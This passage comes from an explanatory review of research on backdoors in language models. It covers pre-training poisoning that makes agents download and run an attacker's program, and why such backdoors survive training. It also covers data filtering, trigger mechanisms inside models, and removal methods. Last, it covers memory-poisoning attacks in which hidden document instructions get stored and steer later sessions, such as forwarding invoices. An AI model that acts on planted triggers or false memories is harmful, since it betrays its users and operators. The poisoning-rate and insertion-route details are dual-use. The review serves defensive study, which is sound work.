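These results are encouraging, but the corrective examples dealt directly with the choice of language, which was what the backdoor changed. Developers have a good idea of what harmful answers look like and can write examples against them, but they would have less reason to write examples against an arbitrary behaviour they had never thought of. A few hundred documents may also be enough to plant a backdoor but too few to make it last. However, Zhang and colleagues saw gibberish output survive SFT and DPO with 1 million poisoned tokens,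 little more than twice the number in 250 of Souly's documents, so for that behaviour, making a backdoor last may not take much more data than planting it.

### Agents that run an attacker's command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more harmful behaviour than producing gibberish. They wanted an agent that operates a computer by typing commands to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing when it encounters the trigger. Nobody had shown before that an attacker could plant such a behaviour through pre-training data alone.

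The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent, starting with SFT on command-line tasks, general instructions and safe answers. Next came DPO on safety examples, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check. The main results are averages over three training runs.

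The researchers used two types of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text that can appear in the user's request without any action by the attacker. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the attacker's command. The table also gives the average success rate for a single response. Brackets show the lowest and highest of the three runs.

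| Parameters | Ordinary text: at least once in 32 | Ordinary text: single response | Rare string: at least once in 32 | Rare string: single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the count over 32 attempts because an agent in use may meet the trigger many times, and one success is enough to take over a machine. That is reasonable for judging the danger to a company with many users. The single-response column is the better guide for one request, and the difference between the triggers is even larger there, with about one response in two for one trigger and fewer than one in fifty for the other.

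The risk was also uneven. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success with the rare string, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so some prompts, and some training runs, must have been much more vulnerable than others. This makes spot checks unreliable, since even a tester who knows the trigger might try it on prompts where it rarely works.

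These figures come from the more effective of two designs for the poisoned documents. The other design's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 3.2% for ordinary text and nearly zero for the rare string, again counting one success in 32. This type of attack can therefore work, but success is far from guaranteed.

Post-training brought the backdoor out more than it removed it. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded on an average of 30.2% of prompts after pre-training, with runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to format, since a base model has not yet learned how to respond as an agent and so has little opportunity to show the backdoor. A developer who tested only the base model could have missed the backdoor.

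Ordinary tests would have missed the poison too. On common benchmarks after pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned models chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean one. On a standard set of harmless command-line requests, no post-trained model produced the attacker's command. When the researchers removed the trigger from the rare-string prompts, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses. Models without poison never produced it, with or without a trigger, so the poison was clearly the cause.

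The evidence is weaker at lower poisoning rates. With the rare string and a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at a rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase at the lowest rate to noise, since each rate had only one run. Other single runs were just as erratic. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a smaller corpus with a quarter of the usual poisoning rate reached 20.8% with the rare string, more than double the best of the three runs at the full rate. These results are too erratic to establish a threshold.

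With 250 poisoned documents, success was 0% in all five runs. This only appears to contradict Souly and colleagues, because the documents were much shorter, and a document count means little without the documents' length. In the run at 0.0005%, 2,500 documents came to about 500,000 tokens, or 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held about 50,000 tokens. That is an eighth of the text in Souly's 250 documents. The behaviour was also more complicated, and full post-training followed.

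All of these backdoors produced one fixed command. Hu and colleagues did not test whether pre-training poison can teach a model to adapt its behaviour to the context, such as by adding a different security hole to each program, as the 2024 coding model did. They also left out mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training in which many developers now train the model on more high-quality text. Nobody knows whether mid-training would weaken such a backdoor.

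### Are larger models more vulnerable?

In every configuration that worked, Hu and colleagues found that poisoning was more successful in larger models, and the trend showed no sign of levelling off by 4 billion parameters. They expect frontier models, which are hundreds of times larger, to be at least as vulnerable, though other evidence makes this less certain.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for planted beliefs, with larger models retaining much less of the bias after later training. The researchers pre-trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, then applied the same clean SFT to all of them. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poison shifted preferences by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest base model and 19.0 in the largest. After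 SFT, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. The largest model was also trained on about 20 times as much poisoned text as the smallest, because the amount of training data grew with model size while the poisoning rate stayed fixed.

Differences in experimental design may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens in their main runs, so the larger models had more capacity but no extra clean text to dilute the poison. Graf and colleagues increased the data along with model size. But Zhang and colleagues also kept the amount of data fixed, and among their attacks only prompt leakage clearly increased with model size. The others showed no pattern that size could explain. Their largest model was also trained the least for its size, on about 14 tokens per parameter compared with over 160 for the smallest,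 and this could have hidden a trend.

The behaviour probably matters as well. Larger models may more reliably learn a rule that links a trigger to a command, and clean post-training never contradicts that rule. A slight preference for one carmaker may be easier to remove. The experiments do not separate these explanations, and Graf and colleagues used such small models that the two trends cover ranges of model size that barely overlap.

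Souly and colleagues report a more limited but more consistent finding. The number of documents needed to plant a gibberish backdoor hardly changed across models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This is enough to reject the idea that a large corpus dilutes poison until it is harmless, but it doesn't show whether larger models keep a backdoor for longer. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers test this directly by adding a few harmless backdoors to their own large pre-training runs, at different rates, and checking which remain at the end.

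### Filtering the data and tracking where it came from

Developers already filter pre-training data, mainly to remove duplicates and low-quality text, and this sometimes catches poison as well. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted a harmless secret response in a model so that a dataset's owner could prove that somebody had trained on the dataset. A standard quality classifier marked every one of the poisoned texts as low quality. However, *Winter Soldier* did not try to make the texts inconspicuous, and an attacker would have good reason to.

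Poisoned text that reads naturally is harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues expect a perplexity filter to catch some gibberish and a toxicity filter to catch some jailbreak examples, but they think texts promoting a product or a false fact would pass most filters because the writing is not unusual. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test on fine-tuning data that supports their doubts. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones, then applied three kinds of anomaly detector, set to flag the most suspicious 2%, and a language model acting as judge. Most of the set-ups found no poisoned examples, although flagging 2% at random would have found about two.

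If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack to work, filtering out most of them may not help. Suppose a filter catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents. The remaining 250 match the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. This is why Hu and colleagues say that a filter would need to find nearly all of the poisoned documents.

Graf and colleagues measured what happens to poison on its way through a real pipeline. They looked at public comment sections, where anyone can add text to somebody else's page, and simulated the whole process on stored copies of web pages so as not to tamper with live sites. The chance that a poisoned comment ends up in the training data is a product of three probabilities:

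P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction, which strips menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the comments. The filters for OLMo's current training data then let through 5.5% of the affected pages. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. The estimate covers only one set of filters, and some sites may block automated comments in ways that a stored page does not show.

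The filters removed nearly 95% of the affected pages, but they assessed each page as a whole and did not check for poison. Pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%, so a poisoned comment on a good page has a good chance of getting through. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training, which works better against certain attacks. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and prompt-repetition attacks, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies kept their meaning.

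A document's source might help reveal poisoning when its wording does not. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page over time to see what strangers have added. Websites could help by requiring a login or limiting how fast people can post. The researchers did not train models to test these proposals. Developers would also lose some useful text, since a lot of what people know is in forums and comment threads.

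Attackers can also poison respected sources. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the changes to appear in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the OLMo corpus, so these changes alone could poison up to 0.27% of the data, nearly three times the rate in their main experiments. OLMo's developers had also exempted Wikipedia from their toxicity filter. Hu and colleagues recommend knowing where data comes from, but they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before running them, because nobody can guarantee that a web-scale corpus is clean.

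## Why do some hidden behaviours survive training, and what removes them?

The simplest explanation for why hidden behaviours survive is that training corrects what a model does on the inputs in its training data, and a developer who does not know the trigger will probably leave it out. This explanation is incomplete, because some backdoors fade even though nobody trains on their triggers. Several methods can now suppress a backdoor in test models without knowledge of the trigger, but most need a good guess at what the backdoor does, and developers have no reliable way to check that any of these methods has worked.

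### How training can miss the triggered behaviour

For each training example, the training program compares the model's output with the desired one and computes a loss, a number that is larger the more the two differ. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. If no example contains the trigger, the loss does not depend on what the model does when the trigger appears.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates this with a small model that answers factual questions. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima. If a certain short phrase comes before the same question, the model agrees that it is Quito. It gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, as it would without the backdoor. More training on ordinary questions could raise that figure, but none of those questions would contain the phrase,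 so the training would have no examples of the backdoored behaviour to correct.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, measured both kinds of input in five models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. They gave the models further safety training with DPO, without the triggers, and used a separate model to score the safety of the responses. Higher scores are safer. One of the five models gave these results:

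| Input | Score before DPO | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 3.36 | 3.90 |
| Prompt with the trigger | −4.59 | −4.34 |

The training made the model safer on ordinary prompts, but the second row barely changed. A developer who could measure only the first row would conclude that the model had become safer overall.

In three of the other models, though, the same training raised the triggered score by between 4 and 6 points. The responses were still unsafe on average, but they had improved without any training on the trigger. In the fifth model, DPO made the backdoor stronger. Such side effects are possible because the model uses many of the same weights for both kinds of input. For one small training step, a standard approximation gives the effect on the triggered behaviour:

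new L_trigger ≈ old L_trigger − η × (g_trigger · g_ordinary)

L_trigger is the loss on triggered inputs, with good behaviour as the target, and η is the learning rate. Each g is a gradient, a list of how much the loss on one kind of input would change with each weight. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the sum is positive, safety training on ordinary inputs also weakens the backdoor. If it is near zero, the backdoor stays as it was, and if it is negative, the backdoor gets stronger.

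The formula also fits two results from attempts to replicate the sleeper agent experiment. Higher learning rates (a larger η) removed more of the backdoor, and training the model to talk like a pirate often worked where ordinary fine-tuning had failed. A model that already answers ordinary questions well has little to correct, so g_ordinary is small, whereas learning a new style of speech requires large changes. This explanation is plausible, but nobody measured the gradients.

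### Why the gibberish stayed and the jailbreak faded

The absence of a trigger from later training does not fully explain why a backdoor survives. Of the backdoors that Zhang and colleagues planted in pre-training data, the gibberish backdoor survived later training but the jailbreak did not, although neither trigger appeared in that training.

Safety training may have removed the jailbreak because the safety data directly conflicted with it. But conflict with the training data cannot by itself explain why the gibberish survived and the jailbreak did not, because the clean data conflicted with both. The harmful requests in the poisoned documents came from a public collection of conversations, and Zhang and colleagues used safe responses from the same collection in post-training. The model therefore learned harmful answers to a type of request when the trigger was present, and later learned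 safe answers to the same type of request without it. The clean data also conflicted with the gibberish, since every example taught the model to answer in coherent sentences.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the conflict explanation separately. Later work on removal methods partly tests it, because researchers usually include plain fine-tuning without the trigger as a comparison. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) varied the trigger but kept the model, hidden behaviour and safety data the same. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han et al., 2026) applied the same four attacks to several models. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun et al., 2025) compared ways of planting a backdoor that makes a model misjudge whether a film review is positive. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after fine-tuning.

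| What the researchers varied | Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, in Llama 3.1 8B | Random string | 84% | 58% |
| | Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% |
| | A particular sentence structure | 78% | 24% |
| Model, averaged over four attacks | Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 53% |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 2% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 1% |
| Planting method and trigger, in Llama 2 7B | Poisoned training data, several triggers needed together | 100% | 100% |
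| | Direct editing of a few weights, one rare word | 100% | 5% |

In the first two groups, fine-tuning taught the models to refuse harmful requests, which conflicted directly with the backdoors. This nearly eliminated some backdoors and left others mostly intact. Conflict with the training data may help remove a backdoor, but the result also depends on the trigger, the model and how the attacker planted the backdoor. The results in the first group come from single training runs, so small differences between them mean little. The last group also gives reason to be cautious about general rules. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that backdoors made by editing weights are especially resistant to fine-tuning, yet in their own tests on Llama 2, fine-tuning removed nearly all of them.

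A second possible explanation, which Zhang and colleagues only suspect, is that their models were too weak to learn the jailbreak. They reported sample outputs from the jailbreak models before post-training but no success rate, so it is unclear how well the models had learned the backdoor before safety training. Li, Iwahana and their colleagues easily taught fully trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer harmful requests when a trigger appeared. This makes the explanation more plausible, but they used fine-tuning or weight editing rather than poisoned pre-training data. A proper test would put the same poison into a much longer pre-training run.

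The strength of the original learning might also matter. Zhang and colleagues varied the dose only for the gibberish behaviour, which became less persistent at very low doses, and not for the jailbreak. The developers of Apertus, an open model family, put 50 conversations with a trigger into its pre-training data, each of them twice, but the trigger does not work reliably in the released models. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) suspect that there were too few examples. Dose cannot be the only factor, because the most persistent backdoor in the Llama replications came from a relatively short period of training.

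### Separate features for the trigger and the response

Researchers in Paris have looked for a more direct explanation inside Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. When one of these triggers follows an English prompt, the model continues in French or German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether the trigger had its own components in the model. They identified the most important attention heads, the parts that move information between words, by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Three to six of the ten most important heads for the trigger were also among the ten most important for choosing the output language in ordinary text, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The trigger seems to use components that the model already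 had for choosing a language.

Antoun and colleagues then tried to separate recognising the trigger from producing the response. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, and b is a fixed baseline. Each d is a direction that represents one feature, and each h is the strength of that feature for the current input. Most of the h values are zero, so researchers can examine the few that are not.

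The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but inactive on translation requests and ordinary text. They included the translation requests to exclude features that simply respond to French or German. They then removed each candidate feature to see whether the trigger stopped working, and added it to prompts without the trigger to see whether the model would change language.

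Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the response. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the output of an attention layer identified the French trigger without error. Removing the selected features at that point had no effect, and adding one produced French only 1% of the time. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model adds to, had much larger effects. Removing a selected set of them reduced the rate of French responses from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time. Removing features worked just as well for German, but adding them almost never made the model switch to German. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of German in the model's training data.

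In the model's late layers, the features that best distinguished triggered prompts seemed mainly to reflect the output language that earlier layers had determined. Removing these features did not reduce how often the model responded in French.

These findings suggest why a backdoor can be hard to train away. Its response may rely on an ability that the developer wants to keep, such as writing French, so the harmful part is the link between the trigger and that ability. Ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so training on them may do little to change that link. Training might also weaken the link without removing the part of the model that detects the trigger, which could be why some suppressed backdoors come back. Antoun and colleagues did not test either idea, because they did not put the models through safety training. They also caution that backdoors with other responses may work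 through different parts of a model. Their autoencoders for the 24-billion-parameter version did not train reliably.

Their best results depended on knowing the trigger, because they had added triggered text to the autoencoders' training data. They repeated the work without any such text, to imitate an auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know what triggers it. The best valid test then reduced triggered French only from 75% to 39%, and triggered German from 92% to 39%.

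### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

The four methods below need less information than this, but all of them require access to the weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to someone else's model cannot use them.

**Latent adversarial training.** Where ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts, Sheshadri and colleagues searched among the model's activations. For each prompt x, they found a small change δ to the activations that made a bad response more likely, then trained the weights θ to give the good response despite the change:

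1. Choose δ, within a size limit, to minimise the loss L(θ, x, δ; bad response).
2. Adjust θ to minimise the loss L(θ, x, δ; good response).

Ideally, some of these changes resemble the internal effect of the real trigger, whatever its wording. In the model from the earlier table, the score on triggered prompts rose to 0.00, a large improvement on −4.34 after DPO alone. Ordinary prompts scored 3.95, however, so the trigger still had some effect. The method weakened the backdoor in all five models. Sheshadri and colleagues called the method a solution to the sleeper agent problem, but that goes beyond their evidence, since they did not test it on Anthropic's sleeper agents or on any model with more than 10 billion parameters. They also found it difficult to tune.

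**Pruning.** Li and colleagues tried to find the neurons that a backdoor depends on and reduce their influence. They had noticed that a trigger makes the activations for a harmful request look more like those for a harmless one, so their program searches for short strings with the same effect. It then reduces the influence of the roughly 0.1% of neurons that react unusually strongly to those strings. Most of the strings looked like nonsense and had little or no connection to the real triggers, but they worked about as well. It is unclear whether they activate the backdoor or exploit a more general weakness, because similar searches can find strings that jailbreak models with no backdoor. Reducing the neurons' influence too much caused a sharp loss of ordinary ability.

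**Dilution with clean knowledge.** Chen and colleagues had in mind a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model and does not trust the result. The customer still has the original model and some clean training data, so they can fine-tune a small clean version themselves and blend the two. In the simplest form, each weight in the blend is a weighted average:

θ_blend = t × θ_clean + (1 − t) × θ_suspect

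The researchers mostly used a variant of blending that follows a curve between the two sets of weights. They also added dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger, but most of the protection came from blending. With Llama 2 and one of the hardest attacks, definitions alone reduced the attack's success rate only from 100% to 98%, while both together reduced it to 3%. When the attacker had prepared for blending, the success rate after treatment was between 9% and 15%.

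The method is limited against pre-training attacks because the clean version starts from the same pre-trained model as the suspect one. If that model was already poisoned, both versions would contain the poison, and blending them would not dilute it.

**Shared mechanisms with a known backdoor.** Iwahana and colleagues plant a second, "dummy" backdoor and then train it away. They chose this approach after comparing how different triggers change the model's activations on average. For triggers of the same type, such as two random strings, the changes pointed in nearly the same direction in the middle and later layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 (1 means the same direction). For triggers of different types, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8, as long as both backdoors led to the same behaviour.

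Two backdoors might look alike inside the model only because they produce similar answers. The researchers tested this with ordinary jailbreak prompts that led to closely matching answers. The activation changes from these prompts were less similar to either backdoor's than the two backdoors' were to each other. The comparison used only 16 examples, so it is modest evidence for a shared mechanism.

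To remove an unknown jailbreak backdoor, the defender first uses 200 examples to train the model to answer harmful requests when it sees a dummy trigger. The defender then uses another 200 to train it to refuse when the same trigger appears. Both steps together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. The unknown backdoor nearly disappeared as well, even though the defender's data never included it.

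The four methods were tested on different backdoors with different measures, so the table cannot rank them.

| Method | Access needed besides the weights | Models tested | Effect on triggered behaviour | Ordinary ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Examples of good and bad responses | Five, all under 10 billion parameters | In one model, safety score rose from −10.1 to 2.5, against −4.3 with DPO alone | Less than 1 percentage point on a knowledge test, compared with DPO alone |
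| Pruning (Li and colleagues) | Harmful and harmless prompts | Five with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one with 70 billion | Average success fell from 65% to 3% in the smaller models, and from 57% to 7% in the largest | About 3% on average |
| Dilution (Chen and colleagues) | The original pre-trained model and about 10% of the clean training data | Five with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Success fell below 7% on classification tasks, but was still 16% in the worst chat test | Usually under 3 percentage points, but 14 in one test |
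| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | Knowledge of the type of bad behaviour, with examples | Three with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Success fell from 55–93% to 0–7% | Little in Llama and Qwen; 10–13% of a conversation score in Mistral |

Iwahana and colleagues also tested models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In these tests, the defender added the dummy during the original fine-tuning, and the success rate fell to 3% or less. None of the four groups tested a backdoor that an attacker had planted in pre-training data.

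### Why success on a known backdoor is not a certificate

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure the triggered behaviour before and after treatment. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only ordinary behaviour, which may look equally good whether or not the treatment worked.

More testing without the trigger cannot show that a hidden behaviour is gone. If a known trigger fails on all 99 test prompts, the number Iwahana and colleagues used, a common statistical rule puts its true success rate on similar prompts below about 3%, with 95% confidence. A million prompts without the trigger would set no limit on that rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that passing a test in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside an agent with different tools.

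A method's settings can also depend on knowing the trigger. Li and colleagues did not give their search the real trigger, but they kept only strings that worked at least 90% as well as it did. Somebody looking for an unknown backdoor would not know how well the real trigger works, so they would have to guess the threshold. The method might still work with a guess, but the published results do not show how well.

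A method that works on one set of backdoors may also fail on another. Chen and colleagues tried BEEAR, a close relative of latent adversarial training, on chat backdoors in Llama 2. Afterwards the backdoors worked at most 9% of the time, with little loss of quality. When Iwahana and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1, a backdoor with a Shakespearean trigger still worked 59% of the time. BEEAR reduced another backdoor to 8% but largely ruined the model, whose conversation score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10.

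The clearest evidence comes from a test by Iwahana and colleagues in which the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user, while the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests.

| Model | Dummy backdoor after removal | Unknown backdoor before | Unknown backdoor after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 80% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 83% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 83% | 84% |

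The unknown backdoor still worked about half the time or more in every model, but a defender who measured only the first column of results would have seen almost perfect success.

The backdoors that returned after pirate training show that even a real fall in the triggered behaviour may not be permanent. Sheshadri and colleagues found something similar when they used latent adversarial training to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Repeated training on just two examples restored, on average, about 60% of the lost performance, compared with 75% for models made to forget without it. They say their results support the idea that latent adversarial training removes the underlying mechanisms, but do not confirm it.

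Developers can still use these treatments as a precaution. When Chen and colleagues applied theirs to two models without backdoors, accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting and removing several dummy backdoors with different purposes. This would cover more of the behaviours an attacker might choose, but it would take more computing and might reduce the model's quality. They also acknowledge that when a model can write anything, there is essentially no limit on what a backdoor could make it do.

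## How can a false memory steer an assistant whose weights are unchanged?

A false memory steers an assistant when the system adds the stored entry to the text of a later conversation. The model often treats the entry as something the user really said. Fine-tuning, pruning and other treatments for backdoors don't help, because they repair the model's weights, and this attack leaves the weights unaltered.

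Pulipaka and colleagues found that assistants with a false entry in memory often acted on it when a later task involved the same subject. The entries rarely affected unrelated tasks. The results varied so much across models, products and kinds of false entry that no single success rate describes the danger.

### Writing, retrieval and use

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles someone's email. The agent opens a message with an instruction, disguised as the user's preference, to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. Without memory, the agent might leak one invoice, but if it has memory, it might save the preference and leak every invoice from then on, even after the email has dropped out of its context.

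For this to happen, the system has to write the false entry to memory, retrieve it in a later session, and pass it to a model that acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues describe the process with two formulas. The first covers the session in which the assistant reads the hostile document:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

- U is the input, meaning the user's request and any document that comes with it.
- M is the set of memories that exist before the session.
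- W is the writing mechanism, which produces new entries, or none.
- ∪ means that the new entries join the old ones.
- M′ is the set of memories after the session.

The second formula covers a later session:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

- U′ is the new input.
- R is the retrieval mechanism, which selects entries from M′.
- G is the assistant, which responds to the new input and the selected entries.
- y is its response, which may include actions.

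The attacker controls only the document, which is one part of U. The document does not appear in the second formula, so it can affect y only through M′. The weights are inside G and do not change. The formulas simplify real products, which can also edit and delete entries.

Memory makes it harder to tell good instructions from bad ones. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, points out that a preference the user authorised may properly guide later decisions, while a rule from an outside source may not. The two can have the same wording, so the text of a stored entry may not show who wrote it.

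### Who decides what to remember

Either the model itself or a separate program may write the memories. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), an analysis of the source code of coding agents, found both designs. The model in Google's Gemini CLI has a tool that adds notes to a file, which the agent loads in future sessions. OpenAI's Codex CLI instead creates memories in the background, using one model to extract them from recent sessions and a second to consolidate them.

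Pulipaka and colleagues tested both arrangements. In their version of the second, a separate model called the manager read the user's request and the assistant's reply, but not the document, and then selected what to store. A false claim could therefore enter memory only if the assistant repeated it in the reply and the manager selected it.

An attacker does not always need to ask for anything to be saved. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which an agent comes to write to its memory:

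| What prompts the agent to write | What it stores |
|---|---|
| An explicit instruction to remember something | Whatever the instruction specifies |
| A standing policy, such as saving anything relevant | Whatever the model judges to fit the policy |
| A long conversation that reaches its limit, or the end of a session | A summary of what seemed important |
| A task that the agent has just completed | A reusable procedure for similar tasks |

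With the last three, the model uses its own judgement, so false content may get into memory because it looks useful. Dash and colleagues consider stored procedures especially risky because an agent follows them step by step, whereas a stored fact only informs its reasoning. Some agents also revise their procedures after using them. If such an agent counts every run without an error as a success, a harmful step can become more firmly established each time.

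### How Pulipaka and colleagues tested the three stages

The writing test used 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory that the attacker wanted the assistant to store. In 500 pairs, the attacker aimed to influence what the assistant later said. The false memory promoted a product or disparaged a competitor, pushed the user towards a political view, or gave the user an invented history, such as a criminal conviction. In the other 200, the attacker wanted an agent to take a harmful action, such as sending backups to an outside server or relaxing a security alarm. Half of the tests began with an empty memory and half with harmless entries already stored, which made little difference in most cases.

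The researchers tested six models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, they imitated each provider's own product, including its system prompt, its memory tool and the way it presents an uploaded document to the model. They had to reconstruct some of this from leaked prompts. They tested Kimi and DeepSeek in a generic setup.

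Another 400 tests covered later sessions. Half were conversations of three to six turns, and half were agent tasks in which the model had files and tools. In each half, 100 tests were on a subject related to the false memory and 100 were not. A related conversation could touch on the subject, but the user could not ask for what the attacker wanted.

For these later tests, the researchers put a standard set of false entries into every model's memory. They did not use only the entries a model had stored in the first stage, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had stored too few for its results to mean much. Using a standard set makes the later stages comparable, but it means that the results for the three stages do not come from a single chain of events.

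Language models judged the outcomes, and for agent actions they agreed with human reviewers 97.5% of the time. Agreement was weaker for the conversations, where it can be hard to tell whether a false memory influenced an answer.

### How often the assistants stored the false entry

The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the system stored an entry that meant what the attacker intended. None of these tests included an added defence.

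| Model | Behaviour: model writes | Behaviour: manager writes | Agent action: model writes | Agent action: manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

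When the models wrote their own memories, the rate ranged from 99.8% for GPT-5.5 on behavioural goals to 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on agent actions. The separate manager lowered the rate for every model, with the largest fall, from 64.2% to 13.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on behavioural goals. In a smaller test of five managers, the share of false entries stored ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The figures in the table come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a stricter manager would probably have stored fewer false entries.

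When Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored nothing, it openly refused the hidden instruction in 42% of cases for behavioural goals and 61% for agent actions, often warning the user about it. No other model openly refused in more than 15% of such cases. The others usually answered the user's question and ignored the instruction, which prevents the immediate harm but leaves the user unaware that the document is hostile.

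Success also depended on the attack. When the researchers tried a simpler attack from earlier work, GPT-5.5 stored that attack's behavioural entries only 4% of the time. Testing the model with that attack alone would have made it seem nearly immune. But the same attack succeeded 62–79% of the time against Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek when these models wrote their own memories.

### What happened in later sessions

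In the next table, each cell gives the result for related tasks first, then unrelated ones. "Retrieved" is the percentage of tests in which a separate model picked out the false entry as relevant. "Used" is the percentage in which the entry affected the assistant's behaviour once it was in the context.

| Model | Conversations: retrieved | Conversations: used | Agent tasks: retrieved | Agent tasks: used |
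|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 5 | 42 / 0 | 98 / 13 | 83 / 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 / 6 | 54 / 0 | 96 / 13 | 79 / 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 / 6 | 69 / 2 | 94 / 14 | 60 / 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 / 3 | 83 / 5 | 95 / 13 | 89 / 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91 / 8 | 78 / 5 | 95 / 18 | 82 / 12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 95 / 5 | 85 / 6 | 95 / 15 | 80 / 11 |

On related agent tasks, the false entry was retrieved 94–98% of the time and, once retrieved, used 60–89% of the time. The paper's conference abstract gives 60–89% as the share of successful injections, but the experiment measured use with the entry already in context. Both rates were low on unrelated tasks. A false entry must be both retrieved and used to cause harm, so Kimi's rates of 18% retrieval and 12% use on unrelated agent tasks give a combined rate of about 2%.

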